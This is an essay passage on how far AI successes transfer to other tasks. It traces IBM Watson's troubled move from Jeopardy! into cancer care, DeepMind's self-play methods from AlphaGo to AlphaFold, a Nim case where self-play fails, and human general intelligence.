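When IBM took Watson into medicine, the doubt was about its breadth, since hospital work is very different from answering quiz questions. Exploits like those that beat KataGo were not the concern, because patients don't try to trick diagnostic programs. Many people assumed Watson could handle medicine. A doctor who helped train it recalls, in slides published by NIST, the American standards agency, that e-mails arrived from all over the world after the match. Some premedical students wondered whether medical school still made sense, and some physicians predicted on their blogs that the computer would soon replace them.

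### How the quiz system worked

Watson ran on software called DeepQA, which Ferrucci and colleagues describe. It first worked out from the clue what kind of thing the answer had to be, such as a city, a king or a chess manoeuvre. Then it searched a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, without access to the live web, and collected several hundred candidate answers. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues, and Watson could not answer the rest correctly.

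A quick filter cut the list to about 100 candidates. Watson then put each one into the clue and searched again for supporting passages, which more than 50 scoring programs rated. Suppose the clue describes someone who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, and Watson finds a sentence about Ford pardoning Nixon on that date. A program that counts shared words gives Ford and Nixon nearly the same score, but one that analyses grammar scores Nixon higher because he received the pardon. Other programs compared dates or places. For a clue about someone who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes, and Watson could rule out Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

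Finally, a statistical model combined the scores into a single confidence score for each candidate. It had learned how much weight to give each score from old clues with known answers. If the confidence in the best candidate was high enough, Watson buzzed. By 2010, Watson could attempt the 70% of clues it was most confident about and get about 85% of those right.

*Jeopardy!* suited this design in several ways. Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017), in *WatsonPaths*, point out that some document usually states the answer to a clue outright, so the main difficulty is finding the document and extracting the answer. Each clue also has one short answer that the show has already approved, which gave IBM thousands of examples for training and testing. And a contestant who is unsure can stay silent. (Watson's speed on the buzzer, which helped it on television, was of no use in a clinic.)

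A patient's case is different. Lally and colleagues give the example of a 32-year-old woman with diabetes, failing kidneys and low haemoglobin, whose red blood cells look normal. She probably lacks erythropoietin, a hormone made by the kidneys. This isn't written in any document about her, so someone has to infer it from several facts: low haemoglobin means anaemia, a lack of erythropoietin causes anaemia with normal-looking red cells, and damaged kidneys make too little erythropoietin.

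Mistakes are also more serious in medicine than on a quiz show. Popular Science's *IBM's Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011) notes that 80% confidence was enough for Watson to risk money on the show, but in a diagnosis it leaves a one-in-five chance that the patient has something else. The medical version therefore listed several possible answers with a confidence level for each. Kohn (2012), IBM's chief medical scientist, told doctors in *Clinical Decision Support* that Watson did not make a diagnosis but provided information to help the clinician decide.

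### What IBM's tests found

IBM had early evidence that the software could handle new kinds of question after some adaptation. In 2008, Ferrucci and colleagues tried it on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research competition whose questions are worded more simply than quiz clues. Without changes, it answered about 35% correctly, compared with more than 50% of *Jeopardy!* clues at the time. The team then spent a few weeks adding components from two older TREC systems and retraining the final ranking, and accuracy rose above 60%. In 2010 they repeated the experiment with a better version, which scored 51% before adaptation and 67% after.

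The two older systems were built for TREC and scored below 15% on *Jeopardy!* clues. Watson transferred much better between these two sets of short factual questions, and its adapted version beat both older systems on TREC.

Adapting Watson to medicine took more work. The NIST slides list three kinds of adaptation: adding medical textbooks, journals and guidelines to the library, retraining on medical questions with known answers, and writing new programs to analyse medical language. The training questions came from Doctor's Dilemma, the quiz for doctors that IBM had already used to test the unchanged system. Kohn thought some of the old programs could be reworked too. For example, software that reasoned about geography might follow pain moving from the fingertips up the arm.

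Doctor's Dilemma was still close to *Jeopardy!*, with questions such as which gene's mutations cause a particular disease. For a harder test, Lally and colleagues used 500 questions from medical exam preparation books. Each question describes a patient and offers about five possible answers. The researchers compared the medically adapted Watson with a simple keyword search and with WatsonPaths, a new system that broke each case into smaller questions, put those to Watson and combined the answers.

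| System | All 500 questions | The 156 diagnosis questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Watson adapted to medicine | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% |

Guessing would score about 20%. The differences on the full set are too large to be luck, so both Watson and the new method improved accuracy. But the best version got more than half of the questions wrong, even though it could choose from a list and the researchers had left out questions that needed an image. According to Lally and colleagues, Watson did well when one phrase pointed strongly to a diagnosis, but irrelevant details in a long description could obscure the right answer.

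IBM's researchers had known that moving Watson to a new field would be hard. Ferrucci and Brown (2012), in *AdaptWatson*, wrote that it required inventing new technology for problems without straightforward solutions, and that general methods were very hard to develop without plenty of example questions and answers. They expected such moves to become easier as IBM built up a stock of methods, though this was still a hope.

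### The MD Anderson project

After *Jeopardy!*, "Watson" became the name of many systems. In IEEE Spectrum's 2015 article *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, the project's research director, Eric Brown, described Watson as a "collection of cognitive-computing technologies" that IBM combined differently for each product. The Cleveland Clinic, the insurer WellPoint and two cancer hospitals, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and MD Anderson in Houston, each worked with IBM on a separate version.

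MD Anderson wanted a system that would read its patients' records and recommend treatments. Lynda Chin, who led the project, told the health news site STAT that teaching a machine to read a record was "a lot harder than anyone thought" (*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, Scientific American). Her team spent many hours on the problem because doctors use abbreviations and shorthand, make mistakes and all write differently.

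Others had the same trouble. The doctor behind the NIST slides reviewed records from the American veterans' health system with IBM's team, who were surprised at how primitive the records were. Nobody could search a patient's record for a word such as "rash". Doctors pasted the same test results into note after note. They also added entries to a patient's list of problems but rarely removed any, so the lists contradicted themselves. Software had difficulty even with tidy text. When Lally and colleagues had software pick out the medically relevant facts from exam questions, it found 65% of them, and 29% of what it picked out was wrong.

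Chin's team also had to work out how to test such an adviser for safety and fit it into doctors' daily work, but she told STAT that the "showstopper" was a shortage of data. To improve on existing care, the system would have had to find groups of patients who respond differently to a treatment. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients is not many once divided by tumour type, earlier treatment and side effects, and Watson had no network of hospitals to supply data on more patients.

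MD Anderson spent more than three years and over $60 million, much of it on outside consultants, before it shelved the project. The project's end became public in February 2017, when University of Texas auditors reported that it had broken purchasing rules. The auditors examined contracts and payments, and explicitly gave no opinion on whether the adviser worked. IBM maintained that the hospital could have put the adviser into use. MD Anderson had meanwhile switched to a new records system, and nobody had connected the adviser to it.

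This project relied more than IBM's other main cancer project on the ability Watson had shown on television, extracting facts from ordinary language. It never reached routine use, so there is no record of how its advice would have affected patients. It shows that Watson's skill with edited text, such as encyclopedias and quiz clues, did not carry over easily to hospital notes.

### What Watson for Oncology was

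Hospitals around the world bought Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering. A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details, clicked "Ask Watson" and received a list of treatments in three colours: green for recommended, orange for options to consider and red for treatments to avoid.

At first the partners planned to learn from many real patients. InformationWeek's *IBM Watson Finally Graduates Medical School* describes a hospital database covering more than 20 years, which a manager there said embodied "the thinking patterns of all our experts". A team was to start with the most common kind of lung cancer, converting doctors' free-text notes into usable data and developing training cases with 14 to 20 items of information each.

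The finished product's recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. STAT's reporters, whose account is in Scientific American, watched three cancer specialists and five IBM engineers prepare the system for bladder cancer. The group had to decide what it should recommend when the disease persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. Surgery rarely cures such patients, and there was little evidence for the alternatives. One doctor remarked that nobody knew whether to mark an option green without evidence, but they had to choose a colour, and they did. Later sessions would reinforce the training with real cases from the hospital, but even then the system learned which treatments the doctors preferred, not whether patients lived longer.

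On *Jeopardy!*, Watson used the passages it found to help determine its answer. Watson for Oncology searched medical literature only to find articles to accompany a recommendation it had already made, so the articles could fit the patient poorly. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended drugs called taxanes for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only when the cancer had spread there, and the study Watson displayed in support was about patients whose cancer had spread.

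There are good arguments for copying experts. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the hospital's influence "a very unapologetic bias" and thought that vast experience was the next best thing to randomised trials. Many cancer patients never see a specialist from a leading hospital. IBM celebrated the hospital's role in its press releases, so STAT went too far in comparing the system to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside.

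Even so, customers misunderstood what they were buying. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". The head of a New Jersey hospital group believed that Watson's database showed how clinicians around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's health division, told STAT that the amount of data removed any bias introduced by the hospital that trained Watson. IBM later said she had meant Watson in general.

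These beliefs describe the machine from the quiz show, which read a huge library and weighed the evidence itself. Watson for Oncology shared its name and some of its text-processing software but arrived at answers differently. Its record is weak evidence about how well a winning system transfers to other tasks, because the part that won on television did not choose the treatments. It is better evidence of how far belief in a winner can spread to a product with the same name.

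### "Unsafe and incorrect" recommendations

In July 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM slides from summer 2017. According to the slides, Watson had made multiple "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations because it was trained on a small number of invented patients, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy together with the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding.

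Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that this recommendation had come up in testing and that the man was not a real patient. The hospital and IBM both said that no patient had been harmed, and nobody has produced a case that contradicts them. IBM added that it had improved the software in response to feedback.

Invented cases have some justification, because old records show treatments that doctors have since abandoned and may not include rare combinations of conditions. But a few hundred cases cannot cover many combinations of tumour, age, earlier treatment and other illness, and the doctors who invent the cases will tend to think of combinations they already know how to treat.

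Testing is also meant to find dangerous mistakes. But hospitals were already using the product, and IBM had published nothing that would let them estimate how many such mistakes remained. The absence of harm is weak evidence that few remained, since a doctor reviewed each recommendation before acting on it. An oncologist would notice the bleeding, but a general practitioner might miss it in a hospital without cancer specialists, where the system was supposed to help most.

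### How often doctors agreed with it

Nearly all published research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which its recommendation agreed with that of a panel of doctors. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies of 2,463 patients in China, India and South Korea. Its headline figure of 81.5% counts cases where Watson rated the panel's choice either green (recommended) or orange (for consideration). When only green counts, agreement falls to 52.7%.

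| Cancer | Panel's choice was green or orange | Panel's choice was green |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 89% | 61% |
| Colorectal | 85% | 55% |
| Lung | 80% | 36% |
| Stomach | 58% | 30% |

The headline figure is also slightly too high because it leaves out a Korean study of 656 colon cancer patients. A later review puts that study's rate at 65.8%, and including it would lower the overall rate to about 77%. In the seven studies with full details, the panel chose a treatment that Watson had marked red in almost 10% of cases, and one that Watson had not offered in another 6%.

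The later review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026), covers 26 studies of Watson for Oncology and gives rates of matching recommendations from 23.2% to 95.83%. Both ends of that range come from small groups. The low figure is for 95 breast cancer patients in South Korea, and the high one is for 24 ovarian cancer patients in China, of whom 23 received matching recommendations. The review also lists a rate of 11.9% for 42 Chinese stomach cancer patients, so the true range is wider than the one it gives.

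These large differences had more to do with where the doctors worked and whom they treated than with the software, which was much the same everywhere. Some drugs Watson recommended were not sold in China, and Chinese doctors used others that Watson did not include. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that adding two Chinese alternatives would have raised agreement on lung cancer in one study from 65.8% to 93.2%. Watson also recommended trastuzumab for certain breast cancers, but many patients in China could not afford it and started with chemotherapy.

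Watson also missed temporary or unusual circumstances. In one case it ruled out a standard treatment because of a single poor kidney test. The doctors repeated the test a week later, got a better result and gave the treatment. Another patient had lung cancer and active tuberculosis. The doctors treated the tuberculosis first, because the chemotherapy and radiation that Watson recommended could have let the infection spread and kill him.

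Agreement was usually lower for older patients, who often can't tolerate standard treatment, and for advanced cancer, where there is less evidence. In lung cancer, however, agreement was higher in the advanced stages.

Out-of-date advice explains one of the sharpest falls in agreement between Watson and doctors. When South Korea's national insurance began paying for newer biological drugs, doctors started using them for advanced colon cancer, but Watson kept recommending the older treatments. According to Wu and colleagues, agreement dropped from 64.2% to 20.3%. Mark Kris, the lead trainer at Memorial Sloan Kettering, had told STAT that updating Watson was a struggle. Treatment for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week of a conference presentation, and someone had to enter the new literature and cases by hand.

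### Why agreement is not benefit

Concordance can't show whether patients did better. Suppose a panel chooses the best treatment for 80 patients out of 100. A program that always agrees with the panel scores 100% on concordance and repeats all 20 mistakes. A second program that picks the best treatment for all 100 patients scores only 80%, because it disagrees with the panel on those 20. A third program that repeats the panel's 20 mistakes and gets 20 other patients wrong also scores 80%, though it is right for only 60. Distinguishing the second program from the third requires finding out which treatment was best where program and panel disagreed, and the concordance studies did not do this.

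A high rate of agreement with doctors at least rules out a program that gives bizarre advice, and a low rate may be a good reason not to buy. Scientific American reports that a Danish hospital dropped the project after its doctors agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases. The doctors thought Watson relied too heavily on American studies. Watson could still have been right where they disagreed, but the hospital had no evidence that it was.

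Three studies in the 2026 review also looked at survival. In one, stomach cancer patients whose treatment agreed with Watson's advice lived for 30.0 months on average, and the others for 16.4. But nobody assigned the treatments at random. A patient too frail for the standard treatment gets something else and is also likely to die sooner, whatever Watson recommends. Wu and colleagues raise this problem with one of the two colorectal cancer studies, where advanced disease was associated with both lower agreement with Watson and shorter survival.

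There is better evidence that Watson could help doctors with less training. In an American study of 88 breast cancer patients, specialists agreed with Watson 80.8% of the time whether or not they had its advice. Among doctors new to breast cancer, agreement rose from 62.5% without the advice to 87.9% with it. The advice therefore moved the least knowledgeable doctors towards the choices of experts, which would be an improvement if the experts were right.

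A hospital in Mongolia without any cancer specialists followed Watson's recommendations almost 100% of the time. The man who managed the Watson programme for the hospital's majority owner called this incredibly beneficial. He was hardly independent, but his claim is plausible. At Jupiter Medical Center, by contrast, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patient details, and when STAT visited, Watson recommended a treatment the doctors had already chosen.

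No completed trial compared patients whose doctors had Watson with patients whose doctors did not. Andrew Norden, a former deputy head of IBM's health division, told STAT that requiring such a trial before selling Watson made no more sense than a randomised trial of parachutes. Parachutes don't need a trial because people who jump from a plane without one nearly always die. Cancer patients without Watson still had a doctor, so any benefit from adding it was likely to be modest, and modest benefits are hard to see without a trial.

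### The sale of Watson Health

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The companies did not disclose a price, though press reports put it at more than $1 billion. IBM had paid $2.6 billion for the data firm Truven, just one of the companies it bought for the division. Francisco Partners took over health data sets and software for hospitals and insurers and renamed the business Merative. IBM kept the Watson name and in 2023 used a version of it, watsonx, for a new line of products built on language models.

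The low price confirms that the business failed but doesn't explain why. Technical limits best explain Watson's trouble with diagnosis and medical records. Watson was built to find stated facts, and it did poorly when it had to combine them or read untidy notes. Language models do both far better, so these limits apply much less to medical AI built since. They never explained the failure of Watson for Oncology well, because its central task was to reproduce doctors' choices. Wu and colleagues found that much simpler programs, which follow published guidelines like a flowchart, mostly agreed with panels in 80% to 99% of cases. Their tests were easier, since most took place in countries whose guidelines the programs followed, but the results still show that a panel's routine decisions could be reproduced without technology as advanced as Watson's.

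The shortage of data is a more basic problem. Every *Jeopardy!* clue came with its right answer, so IBM could measure each change to the software within days. A cancer patient receives one treatment, the result may take years, and nobody learns what another treatment would have done. A system that reads every record perfectly can learn what doctors usually do, but it still needs trials or very careful comparisons between similar patients to learn what they should do. Of the four explanations, this one applies most fully to later systems.

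Management made both projects worse. MD Anderson broke its own purchasing rules, and IBM, whose revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row, sold its cancer adviser widely before testing whether it helped. We can learn little from these decisions about what the software could have done if managed more carefully. But a capable model can fail for the same reasons, so a forecast about a later system has to account for the organisations that will sell and use it.

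Marketing explains why hospitals expected so much more than they got. Peter Greulich, a former IBM brand manager, told STAT that the company had "turned the marketing engine loose" without controlling how to build the product. The claims were easier to believe because Watson really had won *Jeopardy!* Buyers of later systems can protect themselves by asking which parts of a product were used in the success its name recalls, and whether anyone has tested the rest. A well-known model's name can likewise cover several versions with different tools and settings. If IBM had sold Watson for Oncology as a software version of Memorial Sloan Kettering's treatment advice, it would have promised much less, and the hospital in Mongolia could still have used the product in the same way.

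## Methods that spread further than the systems that won

DeepMind used AlphaGo only for Go and retired it in May 2017, after the match with Ke Jie. DeepMind's researchers kept rebuilding the training method with fewer parts specific to Go, and applied later versions to video compression, computer code and mathematical proofs.

News reports often confuse the program with the method. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) credits AlphaGo with AlphaZero's wins at chess and shogi. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network from scratch for each of chess, shogi and Go, and the chess network can't play Go, so only the method transferred between games.

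### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo relied heavily on human knowledge, but self-play also improved it. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that the policy network won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older open-source program, when it had only imitated human moves. After more than a million games of self-play, it won 85%. The finished AlphaGo still used the imitating network to suggest moves to its search, so it didn't show whether a program could play well without learning from human games.

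AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, showed that a program could learn Go without human games. DeepMind also removed the hand-chosen descriptions of the board, merged the policy and value networks into one, and dropped the quick simulated games that AlphaGo had used as a second estimate of who was winning. The program started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

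DeepMind trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days. According to the project's leader, David Silver, quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), it rediscovered the corner openings that people had refined over many centuries, then discarded some of them for its own, which professionals now study. Learning without human games also mattered outside Go, because few practical problems come with 30 million examples of expert decisions.

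AlphaZero followed in December 2017 without the remaining Go-specific parts. AlphaGo Zero had trained on rotated and mirrored copies of each position, which are equivalent in Go but not in chess, where pawns only move forward. AlphaZero didn't use these copies, and it allowed for draws. With almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, it became stronger than the best chess and shogi programs of the time. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

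MuZero, published in 2020, no longer needed the rules for its search. AlphaZero looks ahead using software that computes the position after each move, while MuZero learns a substitute for that software. One part of its network condenses the position into a list of numbers, another predicts how those numbers will change after a move and whether the move earns points, and a third estimates which moves are good and who will win. The search then uses these predictions. MuZero played chess, shogi and Go about as well as AlphaZero and also learned 57 Atari video games, though it still had to play the real games to learn.

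### Uses outside games

Google DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) describes a project with YouTube on VP9, an open-source format for compressing video. The compression software sets how much detail to keep in each frame, and data used for one frame isn't available for later ones. This resembles a game, but with two things to score, file size and picture quality. The researchers combined them into a win or a loss by comparing each attempt with the program's own earlier results.

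Dean puts the improvement at about 4%, and gives about the same figure for a MuZero system that decides which data to keep in a chip's fast memory. Though less striking than a 100–0 win at Go, these gains came on problems that engineers had already worked on for years, and 4% of YouTube's traffic is a great deal of data. In Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, a former member of the AlphaGo team says MuZero was also part of Tesla's self-driving system at one time, but he gives no figure for how much it helped.

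Dean gives improvements of 5 to 30% for systems that adapt AlphaGo's method to a single problem. The details vary more than that range suggests.

AlphaTensor (2022) looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. DeepMind turned this into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional block of numbers that represents the multiplication problem. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the block, and the player tries to reduce it to all zeros in as few moves as possible. Each move corresponds to one multiplication in the finished algorithm. The best known method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which dated from 1969, needed 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found one that needs 47, though it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

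AlphaDev (2023) builds short programs one machine instruction at a time and scores them for correctness and speed. DeepMind reported that its sorting routines were up to 70% faster on very short lists but only about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted the routines.

The gains of AlphaChip, which arranges components on computer chips, are disputed. Outside researchers who tried to reproduce its results found that older methods did as well or better. Google replied that the researchers had skipped an important stage of training.

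AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each step is a move, and the program wins when Lean accepts the proof. Here DeepMind put human knowledge back in, because the network first learned from ordinary text, code and human-written proofs before it practised on millions of problems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, and a companion program for geometry solved a fourth, which together earned a silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours in total. (The gold-medal scores of 2025 came from general-purpose models that worked in ordinary language.)

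Dean doesn't think that AlphaFold, AlphaCode and AlphaEvolve are based on AlphaGo's ideas, despite their similar names. AlphaCode uses a language model to write a huge number of programs and filters out the bad ones. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps those that score best. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, which is fewer than the 1969 method needs and works for ordinary numbers too, so AlphaGo's method isn't the only way to make progress on this problem.

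AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, and its training involved no opponent, game or tree search. The closest it came to self-play was a stage in which it also trained on its own most confident predictions. 吳 (2026) therefore makes a common mistake in *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史* by writing that DeepMind extended the logic of self-play from board games to science and that this led to AlphaFold. AlphaGo may well have helped DeepMind to hire people and pay for the project. Hassabis says AlphaGo signalled that the techniques for science had arrived, but this is true of AlphaFold only in the loose sense that both systems use deep neural networks.

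### What the tasks have in common

AlphaGo's method did well in tasks where a computer can work out what follows from a move, the result has a clear score, and trying again is very easy. Hassabis makes the last point about games in Fast Company Middle East (2026), saying that people get to practise them many times. A proof checker and a sorting routine have the same advantages. Cancer care has none of them, and nobody can simulate a patient accurately enough to make up for that, so AlphaGo's method would not have rescued Watson for Oncology.

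Where the conditions do hold, the method now takes much less computing. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that KataGo cut the computing needed to train a strong Go program from scratch about fortyfold. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online strategy game that trained in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The simulator built for it makes practice fast, producing more than 40 million frames of the game per second on one processor.

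### A simple game that self-play struggles with

The game of Nim meets all three conditions, and mathematicians solved it in 1901. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one below another, a player who leaves an even number of 1s in every column can always win.

Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary. From left to right, the columns contain one, two, two and five 1s. Removing the heap of nine leaves none, two, two and four, so that is a winning move.

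For *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) wrote their own version of AlphaZero and trained it on this board and two larger ones. They checked how often its value network correctly classified positions as winning or losing.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% (guessing) |

With seven heaps, the policy network was also barely better than chance. The opening position has three winning moves, and the program hadn't settled on any of them after more than four million simulations.

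Even the five-heap program misjudged some positions. In the opening position, it gave the winning move a weight of 97.9%. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, where the only winning move is to take seven from the largest heap, it gave a weight of 97.4% to taking eight. Judging from the published percentages, its search tried the winning move about nine times in four million simulations.

Zhou and Riis call a program a "champion" if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, and an "expert" if it finds the best move in every legal position. By this strict standard KataGo isn't a champion either, since the ring attack can beat it from an empty board.

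They attribute the failure to the odd-and-even counting. Someone who sees most of a Go board can make a decent guess about who is ahead, but in Nim the heap you can't see can reverse the answer, so knowing the rest may not help at all. Self-play needs slightly good judgement to build on, and that is hard to get in a large game of Nim.

Two control experiments support this. When Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables on the five-heap board, the program picked the best move about twice as often, so the training procedure itself could work. They also tried a variant in which each player owns certain heaps and parity doesn't matter, and the networks learned it within ten rounds. This second control is less convincing because the best strategy in that variant, taking one counter at a time, is easier to learn for other reasons too. Zhou and Riis used small networks, and they do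 not claim that an AlphaZero-style program could never master Nim.

In a follow-up, *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024), Riis trained a network on a million 20-heap positions with the right answers. On new positions, it found a winning move only about 8% of the time. When he also showed it the previous position, it got more than 99.9% right. In his examples, every column had been even before the opponent's last move, so the network only had to find the heap that had changed and cancel the change. He had supplied the answers, though, and has not shown that a program would learn this through self-play.

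Exact rules, a clear score and practice that takes few resources are therefore not enough. The method also needs a task in which a half-learned strategy does better than a random one. Go has this property, and so do most games that people enjoy, since beginners would otherwise never improve. Nobody can be sure that a new practical problem has it before trying the method.

### What other winners left behind

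Deep Blue left little that anyone could reuse. Its special chips could only evaluate chess positions, its evaluation function was tuned for chess, and its basic search technique dated from the 1950s. In 1999, in line with its promises after the match, IBM announced Blue Gene, a new supercomputer for studying how proteins fold. Blue Gene used neither the chess chips nor the evaluation function.

In July 2018, nine months before OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI reported that it had used the same learning algorithm and code to train a robot hand to turn a block. In October 2019, the hand solved a Rubik's Cube in 60% of attempts when the cube was 15 turns from solved, and in 20% of attempts with the hardest scrambles. An ordinary solving program decided which faces to turn, and the network controlled the fingers.

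OpenAI's robot hand had practised in simulation for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. No simulation of fingers and friction is exact, so OpenAI kept varying the simulated conditions to help the network cope with real ones. By July 2021 the company had closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, said that progress was faster in fields with plenty of data. OpenAI later used the hand's learning algorithm, PPO, to train ChatGPT on human feedback, as Antonoglou, a guest of Sequoia Capital, points out.

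Stratego shows how fast a method can improve when the game stays the same. In this board game, each player arranges 40 pieces that the opponent can't identify. DeepMind's program DeepNash ranked third among players on the Gravon website, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues then built Ataraxos, which beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to 1, with 4 draws (*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025).

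Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars. The main run used 16 graphics processors for one week and took 163 million games, at about 1/500 of the computing cost of DeepMind's effort. In games with hidden information, self-play tends to cycle through the same strategies, as it can in rock-paper-scissors. Sokota and colleagues reduced this cycling by starting with large changes to the strategy and strong pressure to keep it varied, then reducing both together. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and before each move the program simulates its options against many of these predictions.

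The match also tested robustness better than most. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned $100 for each win. He won once, which is good evidence that Ataraxos has no flaw a top player can find in 20 games. But researchers found KataGo's weakness by training a program to beat it, and nobody has reported trying that against Ataraxos.

Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to build programs for three other games: a faster variant of Stratego, the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game dou dizhu. The first program beat three players who had each won multiple world championships, and the other two beat the best earlier programs. An article summarised in MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI* suggests that Ataraxos could one day help people make real-world decisions when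 some information is hidden. Its developers limit this to problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. Building such a simulator for a war or a negotiation may be harder than building the program.

### AlphaFold after its victory

AlphaFold 2 is the strongest case of a victory that led to wide use. In 2020 it won CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. Laboratories have worked out these shapes but not yet published them, so programs can't have been trained on the answers. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to laboratory results.

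DeepMind released AlphaFold in 2021 and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, had put predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins online by 2022. According to daily.dev's *AlphaGo at 10*, a summary of Hassabis's anniversary post, 3 million researchers use AlphaFold. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

The step from contest to practical use was unusually short for AlphaFold, because biologists wanted the shapes of proteins nobody had examined and the contest had tested the same system on that task. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is, so users know where to be careful. It still can't replace experiments. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with laboratory measurements and found that even some very confident ones were wrong in places.

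Designing a drug requires knowing how it will bind to a protein, as well as the protein's shape. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, and several similar models predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together. On one standard test, AlphaFold 3 predicted about three quarters of the fits correctly, well ahead of older software. But a model could score this well by reproducing fits from similar pairs in its training data, without having learned why molecules bind.

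In 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested this on AlphaFold 3 and three similar models. They took an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and replaced every building block around the binding site with glycine, the smallest. This removed most of the attractions that hold ATP in place, but the models still put ATP there. When the researchers filled the site with a bulky building block, the models still mostly put ATP in or near the old site, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

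No drug company would choose such a protein, so these are worst-case results. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested the models on ordinary cases, using 2,600 protein–molecule pairs published after the models' training data ended. The models did well on pairs similar to those in the training data and much worse on unfamiliar ones. This weakness matters more in practice, because new drugs are often for targets that nobody has studied much. It may be shrinking. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that DeepMind's owner set up in 2021, reported that a newer system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest of these unfamiliar pairs, but the company has not released the system for others to test.

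Progress with drugs has been slower. In an early project, the company Insilico Medicine used an AlphaFold prediction to find a molecule that binds to a protein linked to liver cancer, within 30 days and after making only seven compounds. But the molecule bound weakly and would have needed much more work to become a drug. Hassabis at first expected Isomorphic's drugs to enter human trials in 2025, and in January he gave a new target of the end of 2026. No regulator appears to have approved a drug designed with AlphaFold. Drug development often takes more than ten years. A good prediction of how a molecule binds can shorten the early stages, but most drugs that reach human trials fail there, usually because they don't help patients enough or aren't safe.

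## Whether one ability implies another in machines

AlphaFold 3 can predict how ATP fits into an enzyme, yet it mostly put ATP in or near the same place even after researchers had blocked that place. This is surprising only if we assume that anything that does a hard task very well can also do related tasks, especially easier ones. The third step of the argument from victories depends on that assumption.

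In people, one ability usually implies another. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even seemingly unrelated ones. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a factor, a weighted average of the test scores that captures as much of the difference between people as possible. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, writes that the main factor, called g, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. It also predicts how well they do at school and work.

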